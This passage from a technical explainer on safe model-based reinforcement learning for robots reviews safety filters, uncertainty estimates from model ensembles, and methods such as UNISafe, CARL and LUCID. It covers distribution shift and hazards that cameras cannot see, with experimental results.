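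This works only if low uncertainty means low error. Eisele and colleagues checked this on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track. They compared five successive models with the simulator on a grid of states. Every action they tested inside the certain region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, and the accurate region was considerably larger than the certain region. The check covers one training run on a system with four state variables, so it doesn't show whether the threshold is as reliable for more complex robots.

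### How safe the learned filter was

On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 motors that must keep its height and torso angle within limits, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than a model-based method without safety measures, an earlier learned filter and PPO-Lagrangian. The method without safety measures earned the most reward.

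The failure counts exclude failures during initial data collection. The model needs data before it can train a filter, and Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints. They used a controller that keeps the robot balanced, added noise to its actions and replaced every second action with a random one. This took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. The comparison is fair because the other methods got the same number of steps before the count began, but a real two-legged robot might fall many times in 4 million steps. Logs from an existing robot could replace this phase if they cover enough different actions.

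Walker needs so much data because the filter has to learn the effects of many combinations of six motors in each state. Its certain region also grew less than CartPole's, and its return stopped improving during training. Eisele and colleagues list exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

The filter is also limited because it separates allowed from forbidden actions with a single boundary. That boundary is exact only if each action changes the motion in proportion to its size, and Eisele and colleagues leave other systems to future work. In the earlier example, where a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right but cannot drive straight on, one boundary can allow only one of the two directions. If the filter allows left and the policy chooses right, the filter forces the robot left.

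## Failures under distribution shift

Ensemble disagreement, visit counts and calibrated error tubes all estimate a model's error from recorded data. They become less reliable under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the data and those the agent meets or plans into. Four different problems cause trouble of this kind:

- An improving agent leaves its own data behind. A robot that learns to run faster reaches speeds it has never recorded.
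- A fixed dataset lacks certain actions. Recordings of careful drivers contain no sharp turns at full speed.
- The environment changes after training. For example, a dry floor gets wet.
- The sensors don't show the hazard. An ordinary colour camera can't measure the temperature of a pan.

More recordings would eventually help the runner and the driver. On the wet floor, only new recordings help, and the robot can't learn the pan's temperature from colour images, however many it collects. A hidden hazard like this doesn't require distribution shift, since the robot can overheat the pan in exactly the conditions it trained in, but it defeats many of the same safeguards that shift does.

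### Latent predictions that drift back to familiar states

As an agent improves, it keeps planning into situations it has not recorded, and it often relies on disagreement within an ensemble of models to flag them. Berger and colleagues tested whether this works in recurrent state-space models, the latent world models behind PlaNet and the Dreamer agents. Their four simulated tasks used camera images and involved swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker run or hop. They trained five times on each task, for a million steps per run. In every run, a separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state.

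The trained policy then acted for 50 steps inside the model, without new images to correct the predictions. Berger and colleagues started these trajectories from the ten states in each run with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

When trajectories started from familiar states, the error grew while disagreement stayed low. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same level, and the error still grew. Models with Gaussian latent variables and models with discrete ones behaved alike. Berger and colleagues show these results as curves, averaged over 500 samples per time step, and don't calculate a correlation between disagreement and error. Some of the fall in disagreement would happen anyway, because a trajectory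 that starts from one of the ten most uncertain states will probably reach less uncertain ones next, but this doesn't explain why the error also grew from familiar states while disagreement stayed low.

Berger and colleagues suspect that well-recorded regions of the latent space act as attractors. In their two-dimensional plots of predicted states, trajectories from unfamiliar states moved towards these regions, whether or not the real robot would have gone there. Once a trajectory arrives, all five networks have plenty of data, so their predictions agree. The researchers treat these plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

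The drift also caused the model, when it received no new images, to systematically predict more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received an image at every step. A trained agent's familiar states are mostly those of successful running, so a prediction that drifts back to them includes high rewards.

The study measured reward, not safety cost, so the claim that latent models hide danger in the same way is only an inference. But if most familiar states are safe, a predicted fall could turn back into normal running after a few steps, with no predicted cost and little disagreement. If disagreement starts at 1 and halves at every step, it adds up to about 2 over 50 steps, and the last 45 steps contribute only about 0.06. A planner that adds disagreement to the predicted cost, as CAP does for images, would apply almost no penalty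 to the part of the plan where the error is largest.

Ensembles that predict physical states, such as joint angles and speeds, behave differently. When one was used for comparison on HalfCheetah, its predictions from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and disagreement stayed high as the error grew. Berger and colleagues show this in a single trajectory, but earlier studies of physical-state models found the same pattern.

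The uncertainty limits that Frauenknecht and colleagues place on predictions are therefore a sensible remedy for these models. In a test they describe on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that is hard to balance, a policy trained in the model raced substantially better than a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving. That result concerns performance; for safety, they cite a predictive filter called UPSi, which makes model certainty a constraint in the planning problem. A simplified version of UPSi substantially reduced failures during training. Both methods are the researchers' own.

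In a latent model, a limit on the average disagreement would miss high disagreement that later fades. A planner could instead end a prediction at the first step that exceeds the threshold, before the trajectory drifts back toward familiar states. This should catch unfamiliar starting states, since Berger and colleagues found disagreement informative about single steps. It wouldn't catch errors that build up from familiar states, because disagreement never rises there. Shorter predictions with frequent new images would limit those errors, but the planner would miss dangers further ahead. Berger and colleagues suspect the problem comes from how these models learn their latent dynamics, so they expect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve it.

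### Actions that a fixed dataset never covered

A dataset supports an action in a given state if it contains similar actions in similar states. Outside this support, the model has to extrapolate, and an agent that learns only from recorded data can't test the resulting predictions. The theoretical penalty based on visit counts would be infinite there, but a neural network always returns some prediction, which may look normal.

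*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that had never entered a certain forbidden zone. When a planned path led into the zone, the model's next image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere, as if it had teleported. A classifier that checks each predicted state for danger misses this error, because the predicted state is safe and only the jump to it is wrong.

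Their method, UNISafe, therefore judges transitions as well as states. It builds on a latent safety filter, which works like the shields described earlier but uses a world model's latent states and a learned fallback policy. The filter needs a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive when the latent state $z$ looks safe and negative when it looks like a failure. Leaving out a discount that helps with training, the filter learns the value

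$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. This is the smallest margin on the way ahead if the fallback policy does its best. If $V$ is negative, the robot can't avoid a failure. UNISafe replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;b\,(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $u$ is the epistemic uncertainty of the transition that led to $z$, $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $b$ is a positive constant. A transition above the threshold counts as a failure, even if the state after it looks safe.

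Using the minimum margin along a path also prevents later steps from offsetting a negative margin. If the margins are 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9, their sum is positive, but the filter rejects the path because the smallest is negative. This gives UNISafe some protection when disagreement rises and then fades as a prediction drifts back to familiar states, but none when disagreement never rises.

To measure $u$, UNISafe has about five networks each predict a distribution over the next latent state. It computes the entropy, a measure of spread, of the pooled predictions and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, even a wide one, as on a familiar but slippery floor.

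Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings. It guarantees that most new trajectories from the same source will have few steps above the threshold, and the designer chooses both proportions. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't cover missed dangers, since even an infinite threshold, which would never raise an alarm, would satisfy the guarantee.

Experiments therefore have to show how well the filter detects danger. In one test, Seo and colleagues recorded 1,000 safe trajectories of the car and defined everything more than 0.6 metres from the centre line as unsafe. The car had never entered this region, so the filter had to recognize it from its unfamiliarity alone. The researchers compared several uncertainty signals against the exact solution.

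| Signal | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with noise subtracted (UNISafe) | 93% | 95% |
| Variance of the networks' mean predictions | 88% | 97% |
| Largest predicted noise | 78% | 88% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Rarity of the predicted state alone | 99% | 56% |

Checks that used only the predicted state missed 44% of the unsafe states. The threshold mattered even more than the choice of signal. When Seo and colleagues raised UNISafe's threshold by 0.3, it recognized only 43% of the unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it recognized to 85%.

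In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data contained 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Recorded failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
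| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding unfamiliar transitions to the known failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. The filter trained only on successes had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, and it did much worse than UNISafe, so recorded failures were still useful. Using the variance of mean predictions led to slightly fewer failures, which could be due to chance, but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. Two standard offline methods, which lower the estimated value of unrecorded actions without identifying unfamiliar transitions, failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

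Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to remove blocks from a Jenga tower without toppling it. They trained UNISafe on 720 recordings, including 90 of collapses. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty. However, the method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing new disturbs it. The researchers don't claim a guarantee for the whole filter.

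### When the environment changes after training

A robot has learned to brake on a dry floor. At a certain speed, its five networks predict stopping distances between 0.99 and 1.01 metres. When the floor is wet, the real distance is 2 metres. The sensor readings for speed and position are the same as before, so the networks receive the same input and give the same predictions.

The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.6 centimetres, but the error is one metre. A worst-case check would plan for 1.01 metres. A penalty on disagreement would need a scale $\kappa$ of about 160 to cover the error, and CAP raises $\kappa$ only after a violation. Detecting unfamiliar states doesn't help either, because speed and position are both well within the data. The outcome of braking has changed, and the robot can observe this only after it brakes.

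Conformal bounds fail for a related reason. They require a new error to be equally likely to have any rank among the recorded errors. On the wet floor, the new error would always be the largest, so the bound would fail every time. The robot needs braking errors recorded on the wet floor to restore the guarantee.

### Training for change and adapting cautiously

A robot can prepare for change by training in many versions of the environment. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called CARL that does this. The agent first trains in simulators where accidents do no harm, and each episode has a different hidden property, such as the width of a car. It then enters an unfamiliar environment where accidents matter, plans cautiously and keeps updating its model with the new data.

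CARL uses PETS, with its ensemble of networks and sampling planner, and adds a prediction of catastrophes such as leaving the road. The main version scores a plan $A$ by

$$R(A)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{H} p_i ,$$

where $R(A)$ is the average predicted reward and $p_i$ is the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at step $i$ with a probability above $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and chose a very large fixed weight $\lambda$. A second version predicts no catastrophes and instead judges each plan by its worst half of predicted rewards.

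CARL was tested with ten random seeds in environments outside the range of the first training phase. In a driving task, the car had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. Training used cars 0.05 to 0.10 wide, and the widest test car was 0.20. With this car, only the version of CARL that penalized catastrophes completed the turn. It drove more slowly and took a wider curve, while the other methods hit the edge in nearly every episode.

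One of those other methods was a planner with the same training and model updates but no penalty, so this comparison isolates the penalty's benefit. The penalty also helped HalfCheetah run when a joint that had always worked in training was disabled. With the penalty, the planner earned a reward of around 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 without it, and had the fewest catastrophes of all the methods. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the penalty led to fewer drops at all six ball sizes.

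Cautious planning didn't always prevent accidents. When the pole in CartPole was at least about twice as long as in training, almost every method failed in nearly every episode, and CARL mostly delayed the failure. Avoiding low rewards also prevented accidents less effectively than avoiding catastrophes directly. The version of CARL that focused on low rewards dropped the balls more often than the planner without any penalty.

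In the driving task, varied training also can't teach the model about a car wider than any it has seen. If a car's centre is 0.06 from the edge of the road, every training car would fit, since the widest extends 0.05 to each side. A network that has learned this perfectly predicts no chance of contact, but the test car extends 0.10 to each side and would already be over the edge. The model needs data from the wider car to correct this prediction, although slower driving and wider turns still reduce the risk.

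Inside the training range, the networks may agree on the probability of touching the edge. At 0.04 from the edge, the 40% of training cars that are wider than 0.08 would touch it. A network that can't observe the width treats this variation as noise, so all five may predict a probability of about 0.4. With $\beta=0.5$, none of them classifies the position as dangerous, but with $\beta=0.25$ they all do.

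This may be why the choice of $\beta$ mattered so much. With a value of 0.25, the agent often did not turn and then sometimes hit other edges it had not encountered in training. A value of 0.75 led to the most collisions with wider cars. Zhang and colleagues found 0.5 the best compromise, but that value may not suit another task.

### Planning for the worst plausible disturbance

Some hidden conditions vary all the time. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the amount of oil can determine whether the egg lands properly or flips over. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give this example for LUCID, a method that prepares a latent safety filter for such bad outcomes. An ordinary world model learns the variation as noise, and a planner that averages over the noise can miss the rare flip.

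LUCID trains a second network, the adversary, to alter the model's predictions so that the outcome becomes as bad as possible. The safety policy trains against these altered predictions. Two limits keep the adversary realistic:

1. The altered distribution must stay close to the original prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. The resulting latent state must resemble recorded ones. Otherwise, the adversary could invent impossible accidents, and the robot would consider almost every action unsafe.

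Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. They score each trajectory by its worst step, so the bound covers all the steps of a new trajectory together, as long as it comes from the same source as the held-out ones. During training, the adversary can exceed either limit but is penalized for doing so.

The tests of LUCID used a simulated car with two kinds of hidden disturbance. One randomly reversed the steering direction, and the other shifted the car's position with random pushes. The failure rate comes from 1,000 action sequences, half of which would end in a crash under the worst disturbance if no filter intervened.

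| Disturbance | Method | Unsafe states missed | False alarms | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering | Average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Reversed steering | Worst of 10 samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Reversed steering | LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Random pushes | Average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Random pushes | Worst of 10 samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
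| Random pushes | LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the fewest failures with both disturbances, although it missed more unsafe states than the method that took the worst of ten samples. LUCID's fallback policy may have been better, because it had trained against harder disturbances. In tests with a real robot arm, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Using LUCID to choose among actions proposed by another policy raised the robot's success rate from 35% to 70%.

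LUCID depends on these disturbances having been present in the training data. Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian distribution and the adversary shifts its mean by $\delta$ without changing its standard deviation $\sigma$. The divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a limit of 2 allows a shift of at most $2\sigma$. A model trained only on dry floors might predict a stopping distance of 1 metre with a $\sigma$ of 1 centimetre. The adversary could add only 2 centimetres, far less than the extra metre needed to stop on a wet floor.

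If half of the training data came from wet floors, the average stopping distance would be 1.5 metres with a $\sigma$ of 0.5. The same limit would then allow for distances of up to 2.5 metres, which includes the real stopping distance. LUCID is therefore a good way to use variation that the robot has already recorded. For a new change, the robot still has to slow down, collect data and update its model, as CARL does.

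### Hazards that the sensors don't show

A world model can also lack the information that safety depends on. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* notes that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested two versions of this problem on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the sensors don't reveal whether the robot is currently violating a constraint. In a prediction gap, they reveal a violation only once it happens.

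In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it below 72 °C. One world model learned from 180 recordings made with a colour camera, and another also received infrared images, which show temperature. Each model had its own safety filter, whose fallback policy was supposed to lift the pan in time. The filter with infrared images lifted it in all 20 trials, while the one with only colour images failed to lift it in 17.

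An ensemble can't fix this problem, because all its networks receive the same images. If a pan at 60 °C looks exactly like one at 75 °C, each network must produce the same output for both. The images also look familiar, so detecting unfamiliar states doesn't help.

Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before deployment to estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes. Colour images removed 22% of this uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%. Ordinary accuracy differed much less, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because safe examples were far more common than unsafe ones.

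The remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images, so it learns how the robot's actions affect temperature. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still contained no more information about the current temperature than before, so the robot couldn't tell when the wax was about to overheat. It lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

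The extra sensor improved the response but did not close the gap. The remedy also works only if the designer knows in advance that temperature matters and can measure it during training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps are harder to identify in more complex environments.

In the prediction gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only a camera put the probability of a spill below 20% in more than half of the cases where a spill followed. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

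Judged only by the overall score, the camera would have seemed sufficient without the touch sensor. On 16-step predictions from held-out recordings, the models with and without the touch sensor both scored about 0.99 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall. But when the two models disagreed, the one with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

Kim and colleagues responded by making the robot hand over to a fallback plan more readily. They used the 50 recorded spills to set the predicted spill probability above which the robot stops pouring, so that it would miss about 12% of spills. This threshold was 2% for the model with only a camera and 24% for the model with touch. Because it was calibrated on spills, it limits missed failures, whereas UNISafe's threshold limits false alarms. The limit on missed failures still holds only if new spills resemble the recorded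 ones.

They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one for each model.

| Model | Spilled from a full bottle | Allowed to pour from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both models came close to the intended 12%, but the robot with only a camera also stopped in 82% of the harmless trials. The fallback made it about as safe as the robot with a touch sensor by preventing most of its useful work. Calibration also required 50 real spills, which is acceptable with rice but not with boiling oil.
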